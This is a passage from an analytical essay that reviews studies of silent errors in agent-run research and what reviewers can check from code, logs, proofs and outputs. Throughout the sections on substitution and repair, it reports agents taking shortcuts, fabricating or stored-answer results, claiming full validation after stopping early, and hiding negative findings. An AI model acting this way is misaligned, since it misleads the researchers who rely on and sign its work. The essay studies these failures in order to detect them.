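These projects were much smaller than the CRUX ones, with experiments of up to 30 minutes each, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a project with 79 sub-agent deployments. The agent also writes the plans and the list of claims itself. If the sub-agent in the hospital example had not treated dropping 900 images as a decision, no plan would mention it and there would be no claim to look up.

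## How do errors reach the conclusion unseen?

If the sub-agent in the hospital example had mistyped the name of the image folder, the test program would have crashed, and the agent would have read the error message and corrected the name. But the program still finishes normally when 900 unlabelled images are dropped. It computes an accuracy from the remaining images, and nothing about that number in the report shows that any are missing.

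A silent error is a mistake that neither stops the work nor shows in the final output. Errors that stop the work waste time and money, but the agent has to deal with them somehow before it can hand over a result. Silent errors can reach the conclusion by at least three routes.

- Inheritance: a step makes a claim that nobody checks, and later steps build on it.
- Substitution: the code runs, but it tests something other than what the paper describes.
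- Selection: each step is sound on its own, and the fault lies in which result the agent kept.

The routes overlap. The sub-agent that dropped the images substituted an easier test for the one the researcher wanted, and the orchestrator then inherited the resulting accuracy figure. However, an inherited error is visible at the step where the claim first appeared, a substitution is visible in the code, and a selection is visible only to someone who knows what else the agent tried.

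### Inheritance: later steps trust an earlier claim

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 runs in which agents searched the web to answer difficult questions. They took 465 questions from three public benchmarks and gave each to three models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in two agent frameworks. They divided each run into spans, which are stretches of work with a single local aim, such as finding candidates or verifying a source.

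Two language models proposed error spans in each run, and human experts accepted, rejected or added to the proposals. The seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on this, which comes to at least 45 minutes of expert time per run. A span counted as an error only if it introduced, relied on or finalised a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the path to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from did not count.

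By that definition, 1,890 of the runs (67.7%) contained an error. Most of the runs that ended in a wrong answer had one, but so did 36.9% of those that ended in a right answer. The team could tell these groups apart because the questions had known answers. A person signing a research paper usually has no known answer to check against, and even if she knew the conclusion was correct, she could not infer that the work behind it was sound.

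Error rates were much higher in spans where the agent made a decision or finalised its answer than in the many spans it spent searching. In failed runs, the first error tended to fall near the beginning or the end.

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 of these runs to build TELBench, which tests whether models can find where a run went wrong. An average run has 12 spans, so picking one at random would hit the first error about 8% of the time. Four models that read the whole run found it in 10% to 16% of cases.

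The team's own method, DRIFT, lists the claims an agent makes, searches the run for support for each one, and traces which later spans depend on it. With DRIFT, the best model found the first error in 24% of runs, but in only 12% of the harder ones. According to the abstract, DRIFT improves first-error accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but the largest overall gain on that measure in the results is 13 points. The gains that reach 30 points are in F1, a score for finding error spans in general.

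Newer models may do better, but the runs are much shorter than a research project, so the problem could be harder in practice. Noticing that something is wrong is still much easier than finding its source. A signer who corrects the sentence that looks wrong in the paper may leave the original mistake in place, along with everything else that depends on it.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, trace one such mistake through a project. They tried four times to take a machine-learning idea to a finished paper with 2025 models, using six agents for planning and evaluation and the coding agent Claude Code for the experiments. The mistake occurred in a project to change how Dreamer, a system that learns to predict its environment from images, evaluates its own predictions.

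1. The instructions mentioned modern machine-learning practices. The agent took this to mean PyTorch, a popular programming framework, although the original Dreamer used a different one.
2. It therefore had to rebuild Dreamer from scratch to have something to compare the new idea with.
3. In the rebuilt version, it passed dummy rewards of zero to the system instead of the real rewards from the task.
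4. The component that learns from rewards learned nothing, the plots showed zeros, and the evaluation scores became meaningless.
5. The rebuilt Dreamer performed 95% below established benchmarks, so no comparison with it could show whether the new idea worked.

The idea itself did not get a proper test either, because a separate line of code cut off the signal that the new version was supposed to learn from. The plan also relied on Dreamer learning from a fixed set of recorded images, but Dreamer needs to interact with its environment.

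In this chain, the agent that evaluated the experiment rated its fidelity "Low", and the team dropped the project. The confident draft came from another of the four projects, which tried to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). A person had to step in to identify that some of that project's outputs were degenerate and some of its results statistically insignificant. The first automated draft still emphasised the positive results and played down the limitations. People toned it down, and a conference for AI-written research eventually accepted a paper about why the detection method fails.

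So Trehan and Chopra document an early mistake that ruined the numbers and a draft that oversold weak numbers, but no single project with both problems. They also report that the agents evaluating experiments often relied on report files written during the experiment instead of the raw logs, and so repeated the files' favorable claims. This could carry an early mistake into an oversold draft. If the evaluator in the Dreamer project had relied on such files, the zeros could have passed into later stages. Four projects are too few to say how often this happens. The CRUX agents committed early to negative results and no later round of review undid that, which looks like a related problem.

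### Substitution: the code runs but tests something else

An agent whose program runs out of memory can process fewer images at a time, which should leave the experiment essentially the same. Or it can shrink every image from 256 by 256 pixels to 64 by 64, which also removes the error message but tests the method on much poorer pictures. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm as a known problem.

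The memory example comes from *Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes ABE-Ralph, a system built to catch such changes. The system first lists what a faithful reproduction of a published paper must contain, including the data, the components of the method, the comparisons and the measures. An agent then reproduces the paper under those requirements. Afterwards the system checks whether the numbers agree with the paper's, whether the experiment is a sensible test of the paper's claim, and whether the code contains the required components.

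Yu and colleagues ran this on 30 papers' worth of experiments from 12 areas of machine learning. They report that 93% of runs executed robustly, but only 13 of the 30 (43%) passed all three checks. The other 17 had one or more of these faults:

| Fault | Runs | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | Tested one of three required configurations |
| Changed the set-up without reporting it | 6 | Skipped a pretrained model after a download error and trained from scratch |
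| Replaced the core method with something trivial | 5 | Looked up exact text matches when the text generator would not compile |
| Ran at a scale where the method loses its advantage | 4 | Simple models beat the paper's method, which reversed its main claim |
| Saved correct results under the wrong labels | 2 | Used non-standard names for the scores |

The lookup matched the expected scores without any training. A signer who compared the results with the original paper would have been reassured, even though the program did not implement the paper's method.

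The overall figure of 17 in 30 overstates how common substitution was, because 16 of those 17 runs had stopped early. The second and third rows are substitution in the strict sense. Together they cover 6 to 11 runs (20% to 37%), and the exact number is unclear because one run can have several faults. The fourth row is harder to classify because the agent ran the right method correctly, but on too small a scale to test the paper's claim.

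The team also switched off each check in turn to see which mattered most. The average score of 44.2 fell by only 0.7 points without the comparison of numbers, and by 5.5 without the check on the experiment's logic. The score is the team's own and 30 runs leave a lot of noise, but one would expect the logic check to matter more if substitutions tend to produce plausible numbers.

Agents in that study had written requirements. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined more open-ended work. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, has 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent receives a description of what scientists knew beforehand and what problem remained, but not how the paper solved it. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps.

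Experts read a selection of runs and sorted the failures they found into 45 patterns. An AI agent acting as judge then went through the code, logs, data and report of all 800 runs. It recorded 12,712 instances of a pattern appearing in a run, or about 16 patterns per run. In 72.1% of the runs, the report's account of the method did not match the code. In 69.0%, the research agent took a shortcut, such as validating its method on a test the method could not fail.

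In two of the runs that the team describes in detail, an agent skipped a computation and supplied the answer directly. In one, the agent was supposed to learn to solve an equation from examples. The task's README file happened to state the exact solution, so the agent submitted that formula without opening the training data and got an error close to zero.

In the other case, the agent had to search for the best configuration of a quantum error-correction code. It submitted a program that contained a real search but returned a stored answer unless someone changed a setting to run the search. The agent disclosed this in a code comment. Someone who read only the results would have no reason to suspect it, and someone who skimmed the code would find a working search.

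The judge's figures need some caution. On 50 runs that people had also labelled, about 85% of its flags matched theirs, and it found 81% of the failures they had marked. A model given only the transcript, in a single call, found 64%. The team had refined its categories on the same 50 runs, so agreement on new runs could be lower.

Both studies regularly found substitutions, and in both the evidence was in files that a reader of the paper would not see. I don't think the 72.1% shows that agents fake their methods in most projects, though, because a mismatch between report and code can be minor. The much lower figure from ABE-Ralph comes from different tasks under stricter instructions.

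### Selection: every step is sound and the result is still wrong

Suppose the pneumonia model does badly at the second hospital, and the agent tries 20 ways of adapting it, none of which really helps. The agent tests each one properly and counts it as a success if an improvement that large would occur by chance at most 5% of the time.

Suppose an agent runs independent tests on 20 worthless variants, each with a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one appears to work. If the agent writes up that one, the paper can describe its data, code and statistics accurately and still be wrong. A reviewer who checks any single step, including the successful test, will find nothing to correct.

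The reviewer doesn't know that the agent tried 20 variants. If she did, she could require a stricter threshold of 0.25% for each variant, which would bring the overall chance of a false success back to about 5%. Or she could ask the agent to retest the winning variant on images that weren't used to choose it. Trying many variants is ordinary research, but it becomes post-hoc selection when the agent uses the same data both to choose a result and to support it.

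The 64% figure holds only if the variants succeed or fail independently. Similar variants that use the same images will often succeed or fail together, which lowers the figure. But an agent can also choose between measures, subsets of patients and random starting points, so the true number of attempts may be far above 20. With 100 independent attempts, at least one false success is almost certain (99.4%).

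Some of Fei and colleagues' categories come close to this kind of selection, but none isolates it. The judge found overclaiming with concealed negative results in 78.1% of the runs. In 68.1%, the agent had replaced the measure the task required with one it could do well on, and in 39.2% it had reasoned backwards from a predetermined conclusion. These labels are broad, and an agent can hide a negative result without having searched through 20 variants for a positive one.

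### How small risks add up

The orchestrator in the Transect run took 580 steps. Suppose each step had a 0.2% chance of introducing a silent error. The chance of having no such errors would be 0.998⁵⁸⁰, or 31%, so the project would have a 69% chance of containing at least one. If the agents caught and repaired four out of five silent errors, the chance of an unrepaired error would fall to 0.04% per step and 21% for the project.

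| Chance of a silent error per step | At least one in 580 steps | If agents repair four in five |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99.7% | 69% |
| 0.2% | 69% | 21% |
| 0.02% | 11% | 2% |

For the signer to be 95% sure that a project of this length contains no silent error, the silent error rate would have to be below about one in 11,000 steps. Counting the steps that sub-agents took would lower the required rate further. However, an error in the project may not affect the conclusion, since agents abandon much of their work.

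The 0.2% is an illustration, since none of these studies measured a rate per step. At that rate, just 17% of AutoResearchEval's 92-step runs would contain a silent error, whereas the judge found 16 failure patterns in the average run. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many of the patterns describe a general weakness, such as a thin literature search, rather than a mistake at one step. Still, assuming that the real rate is lower would be optimistic.

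The calculation also assumes that the chance of an error at one step doesn't depend on what happened before. This assumption is wrong, and it can make the estimate too high or too low. One mistake can lead to others, as in the Dreamer project. Trehan and Chopra also found that agents lost track of earlier decisions and settings as their sessions grew longer. If the error rate rises during a project, a rate measured on short tasks will make the 69% estimate too low.

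But errors with a common cause cluster together, so fewer projects have any. At an error rate of 0.2% per step, a project of 580 steps has 1.16 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, only about 25% of projects would contain any, though each of those would have at least four. Later steps can also expose an earlier mistake, for example when an accuracy comes out above 100%, which also makes the simple calculation too pessimistic.

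### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar arithmetic to real data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured how long people took to do them. Ord found that the results fitted quite well with a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. In statistics, the hazard is the chance of failing at a given moment, if the agent has got that far.

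If an agent's risk of failing stays constant throughout a task, the agent has a half-life, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks will then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. In general, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 0.5 to the power *t*/*h*, where *h* is the half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. A 0.2% chance of error per step gives a half-life of about 346 steps.

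The model implies that high reliability is possible only on much shorter tasks. An agent reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, and 99% only on tasks about one-seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about nine minutes. Ord could check the first ratio against METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, which were 15 minutes for 80% and 59 minutes for 50%. That is about a quarter instead of a third, a difference he considered within the margin of error.

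He also suggested that the model might fit because a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole. That would mean agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

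METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number, fitted about as well as Ord's. The tasks all had automatic scoring and involved no other agents, so Ord left open whether his model would hold elsewhere. METR also counted every failure, including many that would have been obvious to a signer. An agent with a short half-life could therefore make few silent errors, and one with a long half-life could make many.

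Later analyses suggest that the hazard isn't constant. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve and found that the hazard seems to fall as a task goes on, and Ord has since concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life. That would be good news for long projects, because an agent that got through the early stages would be less likely to fail later.

Zhao argues that the data can't show this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, a possibility Ord had mentioned in a footnote. Suppose half of all tasks have a constant 50% chance of failure per hour and the other half a constant 10%. The agent will succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard and the one-hour success rate were still 70%, the later figures would be 49% and 34%. The hazard in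 the mixture appears to fall because runs on hard tasks tend to fail earlier, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on easy tasks.

Running the same task several times can help separate these explanations. If the hazard is constant within a task, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task, because both require two hours without a failure. If the hazard rises, failure is more likely in the second hour of the long task than in the first, so two short successes are more likely than one long one. If the hazard falls, two short successes are less likely than one long one.

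When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For five leading models in the first release of the data, the results suggested that the hazard was not constant or falling. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings depend on assumptions that cannot be verified from the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. Zhao also acknowledges that the apparent rise in hazard may occur because human time is a loose measure of difficulty.

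On all of these accounts, longer projects are less likely to succeed, so a signer has reason to worry more about them. It is still an open question whether step 500 is riskier than step 5.

### Which errors agents find and repair

Agents fix many of their mistakes, and the evidence is clearest for errors that stop the work. Engineering problems such as crashes and numerical failures made up only 7.9% of the failures in AutoResearchEval, and the most common of them ranked 26th out of 45. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, ABE-Ralph and Claude Code, which can read error messages and try again, scored 63 and 62 out of 100 for reliability, while a model that wrote its code without that feedback scored close to zero.

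This evidence is indirect because the studies counted the failures that remained, and Wang and colleagues excluded mistakes from which the agent had recovered. None of the studies reports the share of errors that agents repair, so the "four in five" in the arithmetic above is not based on a measurement.

Agents can also fix an error that doesn't stop the work when they have a definite target to check the result against. In the Dreamer project, one component had to produce images of 64 by 64 pixels. The agent's first attempt produced 31 by 31 and its second 79 by 79. It then changed its approach and got the right size. It also eventually noticed the dummy rewards, after the damage to the results was obvious.

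The CRUX agents also caught some errors by rechecking a result or running another test. These errors, which included the results that sub-agents had invented, would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

A repair can also create a silent error. In another of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the agent had to build a planning method that searches a tree of possible futures. Training finished less than 1% of the required steps in an hour. The agent treated the slowness as a fault and replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method, which ran much faster but was no longer the idea the project was meant to test. The evaluating agent noticed the change and called the method's name a misnomer. If it had missed this, the record would have shown a problem and a successful fix.

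Agents are much worse at acting on flaws in the research itself. In 82.5% of the runs in AutoResearchEval, the agent identified a critical problem in its own work and then reported the conclusion unchanged, which was the most common failure. In a project on forecasting a building's heating and cooling needs, the agent worked out that its baseline was broken. It could have fixed this with one line of code, but it left the baseline unchanged and opened the abstract with a claim that depended on that baseline.

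The 82.5% is among the study's less certain figures, because it measures one of the patterns that take more judgement to label, and Fei and colleagues say they have lower confidence in those labels. They also attribute the problem to the models rather than the software around them, because it recurs in all eight combinations of model and software. But six of the eight used the same software, and no model ran with more than one kind, so the study cannot clearly separate the models' effect from the software's.

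If the pattern is real, some of these errors are fairly easy to stop. Fei and colleagues suggest that the software could refuse a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim that it questioned in its own review. This would not help with an explanation that the agent never considered, because the record would contain no warning to act on.

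## What can the final output show on its own?

A signer can confirm some results without knowing how the agent reached them, even if it made dozens of silent errors along the way. If an agent reports that 8,051 is 83 times 97, she can check by multiplying the two numbers. The check works whether the agent found the factors by a clever method or by a lucky guess after a bug.

The best argument for reviewing only the final output is that some results can be checked independently, with much less work than it took to find them. For these results, the history of the project adds nothing. Even reporting only the best of many attempts does no harm, because a wrong pair of factors won't multiply to 8,051 however many pairs the agent tries. By contrast, an agent that tries 20 worthless ways of adapting a pneumonia model will probably find one that seems to work.

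### Results that can be checked without their history

Few research results are as simple as a factorisation, but some come close.

Reviewers can judge a machine-checked proof from the final output alone. The proof is written in a formal language, such as the widely used Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests every step against fixed rules of logic. If the proof passes, the number of failed attempts before it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

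A score on sealed test data can work in a similar way. Suppose the second hospital keeps 1,000 labelled X-rays that no agent has seen, and its own staff run the finished pneumonia model on them once. If the model gets 900 right, its accuracy on similar patients is probably between 88% and 92%, however the agents trained it. The agents could not inflate this score by dropping 900 awkward images during the project, provided the hospital included awkward images in the sealed set. The hospital also has to limit the number of tries, because agents could otherwise submit 20 versions and report only the best score. It can enforce that limit by counting the submissions itself.

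A program that meets a full specification is also safe to accept without its history. A sorting program, for example, is correct if it always returns the same items in the right order. Most specifications are less complete, and tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, had a model write short Python functions and showed it only some of the tests. Of the 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests, 110 (11%) failed the hidden ones.

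Some of those failures may reflect gaps in the specification more than faults in the program. Auditor models from three families missed 57 of the 110 faulty programs altogether. Two models then judged that in 44 of the 57, the written description did not settle which answer the hidden tests required. In those cases, a signer would have no written requirement to check the program against. The 44 is a rough figure because one of the two models was the agent that ran the studies.

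### Checked and unchecked mathematics

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with Lean versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort per result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

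OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Here again an error was inherited, this time from one paper to another. OpenAI also revised another 14, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but few people had read any of it closely by then, so the true share with errors could be much higher.

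If a result has no Lean proof, someone has to read the written argument, which can be very hard. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that he would have rejected it if he were a journal editor. A final output can therefore contain the entire argument and still be impossible to check in practice. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean verification.

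The number of attempts also matters for the unchecked results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If the model solved 300 of them and produced a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700, then about a fifth of the apparent successes (74 of 374) would be wrong. The 300 and the 2% are made up, but they show how a low rate of convincing mistakes can matter when most attempts fail. Lean proofs aren't affected, because attempting more problems doesn't make a wrong proof more likely to pass the checker.

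Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, along with some errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that Lean hasn't verified. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

### What a proof checker leaves to judgment

A Lean file contains a theorem's statement, the definitions it uses, and a proof. The signer has to confirm that Lean accepts the file and that the proof doesn't add its own axioms or use "sorry", a keyword that lets an author leave a gap. She can then ignore the proof, even if it runs to thousands of lines, and read only the statement and definitions, which are usually far shorter. Her review is therefore more clearly limited than it would be for a CT scan.

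She still has to read the statement, because Lean verifies what is written, which may not be what the mathematician meant. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other. For example, any claim about all real numbers whose square is −1 is true, because no such numbers exist. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who knows what the theorem is for would notice that it is useless.

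The statement can also be right while the written paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They took the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and wrote a deliberately bad proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong, because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original gives 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted that proof, but this doesn't show whether the original argument was correct.

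Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest result in the Lean files needs five, so the Lean result is weaker. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean proof can't confirm that the written proof is correct, but they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

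According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its model may have found two distinct proofs. So a mathematician could reasonably vouch for the theorem based on the Lean file. If she vouches for the paper, she also vouches for its intermediate results, which other people may use in their own work. To check those, she would have to compare the written proof with the Lean proof or check the written proof directly. Bastounis and colleagues describe the comparison as delicate and very time-consuming.

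Lean also can't tell whether a theorem is new or worth proving, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out.

### What readers catch in an empirical paper

Most papers by agents make empirical claims, for example that an adapted model detects pneumonia better than the original. No checker can confirm such a claim from the text. The usual test is peer review, in which experts often read little besides the finished paper.

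NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its reviewers are. In 2014 the organisers gave 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them (26%). One committee accepted 44 papers and the other accepted 43, but they agreed on only 22 of these, so each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 39% of the submissions.

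When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23% of them, and a different committee would again have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. One committee's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that another would accept the same paper. The disagreements may not come from missed errors, though, because reviewers also judge novelty and importance.

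Rejection may be more informative than acceptance. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 programme, later compared reviewers' scores with the number of citations each paper received. The scores did not correlate with citations among accepted papers, but they did among rejected ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but not good ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but the pattern fits the CRUX papers, whose graders could see from the text that the work was weak. It is much less clear that they could have confirmed from the text that a paper was strong.

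Researchers have also tested whether models can find errors in finished papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from 83 published papers with 91 errors, each serious enough to prompt a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported, about 1 in 16, were among the 91. Across eight runs, the models rarely found the same errors twice.

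These results are for 2025 models and probably understate what current ones can do. More recent studies report higher detection rates, but with many false alarms. Dong cites a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer in which models almost always detected flaws planted in statistical analyses, but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts.

### An automated auditor, and what it flags

The detection rate of a check is the share of faulty items it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound items it flags. Either number means little alone, since a check that flags everything catches every faulty item. Dong measured both for CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model audits the work of another company's model. The auditor saw the finished work without its history. An item counted as flagged if any of four or eight separate readings revealed a problem serious enough to block it.

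| What the auditor read | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Short general-purpose programs | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Scientific code, with the whole problem as the task | 87.7% | 68.7% |
| The same code, with one step as the task | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Reported results, wrong in every file | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
| Data tables with planted faults | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

The second and third rows cover the same scientific programs. Each program solved one step of a larger research problem, and the auditor sometimes objected to correct code because it did not solve the whole problem. A better task description nearly halved the false alarms, but the auditor probably also missed more faults.

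Even the better version would leave a signer with a lot to check. If 10 out of 100 steps were faulty, an auditor with the rates in the third row would flag about seven of them, along with 32 of the 90 sound steps. The signer would have about 39 flags to investigate, and about three faults would remain unflagged. With a single reading instead of eight, the auditor flagged 62% of the faulty steps and 20% of the sound ones.

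Some of those false alarms may have been justified. Code counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests, but a separate expert audit found that some of those tests contradict the instructions or reject correct solutions. In the study of reported results, Dong examined all 12 flags on sound items and concluded that eight identified real defects in how the items were built. A signer therefore can't assume a flag is wrong just because the code passes its tests.

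The faulty results most closely resemble a paper with a wrong number in it. In 49 cases, the report, the results file and the run log disagreed. In the other 25, Dong planted the same wrong number in all three, either a thousand times too large or 5% off. A simple program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 inconsistencies but none of the 25 fabrications, because the fabricated numbers matched across all three files.

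The model caught 23 of the 25, with sound reasoning in 21. It usually worked out the answer from the code by hand, and in one case it got 1 where the report gave 1,000. But these were very small programs, and nobody could work out the result of an experiment that took hundreds of GPU-hours by hand.

On the data tables, fixed rules based on the documentation caught 92 of the 140 faults, and adding the model raised that to 112. The model caught some faults that the rules missed, such as swapped columns, but it caught none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows or the 20 with shuffled target values. A paper reporting results from training on such a table could still read well.

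The study has a single author, and models made all the ratings. It used planted faults in the results and data, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Fixed rules and models missed different faults, which suggests that a signer should use both kinds of check. Dong also cites earlier work in which a model auditing AI-run projects did far better with logs and code than with the paper alone.

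### What a rerun proves

If the final output comes with code and data, the signer can rerun the code. If the results match, she knows that this code, applied to these data, produces the reported numbers, so an agent did not invent them or copy them wrongly. Rerunning the code also catches fabricated numbers that are consistent across the files, which comparing the files would miss, because the program still computes the true value.

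The reviewer needs to decide in advance how closely a rerun must match the reported output. In Dong's experiment, reruns missed four faults in which the true output was close to zero. The comparison used a standard tool that by default treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than about 0.00000001. An output of 0.000000000003 could be reported as 0.000000003, which is a thousand times too large, and still pass.

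A rerun can't test anything that happened before the script starts. If the hospital researcher's script loads only the images left after the sub-agent dropped 900, the rerun will reproduce the inflated accuracy exactly. If the script starts from the original images, it must include the code that drops the 900, but the rerun will still match, and she will only learn about the dropped images by reading that code.

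Rerunning the code also doesn't show whether the agent picked its best result from many attempts. If the agent tried 20 variants and supplied the code only for the winner, a rerun with the same data and random starting point will reproduce the winning score. Changing the starting point is a slightly better test because some lucky results will disappear. But if the variant happened to suit the test images, it will probably keep part of its advantage. The reviewer would need to run a new experiment on new images to find out.

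Rerunning code is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and a mismatch in the results is a clear warning. A match is much weaker evidence, since the program from AutoResearchEval that returned a stored answer instead of searching for one would also pass a rerun.

### What only the author can disclose

Two agents could submit identical papers on the pneumonia model, with the same code and data. Both report one adaptation that works, at the usual 5% significance threshold. The first agent tried only that adaptation, while the second tried 20 and left out the other 19. If none of the adaptations helps, the second agent was far more likely to get such a result. Its paper therefore deserves less trust, but a reader couldn't tell which paper that is from the final output.

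Discarded attempts appear in a final output only if the author reports them. When OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, it gave a cost for the successes, but Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noticed that it did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without solving. In October it disclosed the roughly 4,000 attempts. Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems too. Failed attempts matter a great deal to anyone judging how good the model is, though they don't affect whether a theorem with a Lean proof is correct.

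Even a perfect proof also cannot confirm claims about how it was found. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

Reuse of test data is just as hard to see. An agent can truthfully write in a paper that it measured accuracy on images kept out of training, whether it used those images once or had already used them to compare 20 versions. With a sealed test set, the hospital knows how many submissions the agent made, but when the agent controls the test data, the signer has only the agent's account of how often it used them.

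The final output can also leave out changes to the plan. An agent might intend to measure how many cases of pneumonia the model misses, find that it misses many, and report overall accuracy instead. Because both are sensible measures, the paper would look as if overall accuracy had been the plan all along.

Authors can disclose such changes. Dong's paper labels the analyses that were not in the original plan and reports that five of the planned hypotheses failed under rules set in advance. The paper contains only Dong's account of the plan, so a reader would need the dated registration to confirm that the plan came first.

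## What do code and logs add?

The two identical pneumonia papers would come with different agent logs, one containing scores for a single adaptation and the other containing scores for 20. A signer with both logs could probably tell the papers apart in a few minutes, if the agents had logged every attempt and she knew to count them.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for bad research practice in two systems that take a machine-learning project from idea to paper. To measure how much logs and code help in finding it, they then had a model audit projects from these systems, first with only the paper and then with those records as well.

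### Two systems and an invented puzzle

The systems were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, both open source. A paper by The AI Scientist v2 had already passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the underlying models could not have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a method that learns the rule from labelled rows.

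The rows come in three sets. The method learns from the training data, the researcher compares versions of it on the validation data, and the test data are for one final measurement.

The team looked for four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, misusing measures of success, and post-hoc selection.

For the first, the team offered each system 20 datasets under random names and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, regardless of the list's order. The AI Scientist v2 preferred easy datasets when it could see the best known score for each one. Easy datasets made up 47% of its choices with the scores and 18% without them.

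The choice of measure was similarly arbitrary. Luo and colleagues defined two equally good measures and asked for both. When they listed the measures in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first measure in all 20 runs. When they reversed the order, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and used its own measures instead. The team found no sign that either system chose measures to make its results look better.

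### Data that the paper did not mention

To test for leakage, the team randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that hasn't seen the test labels can't predict which ones were flipped, so it can't be expected to score above about 80% or 70%, respectively. A much higher score would suggest that the system had trained on them.

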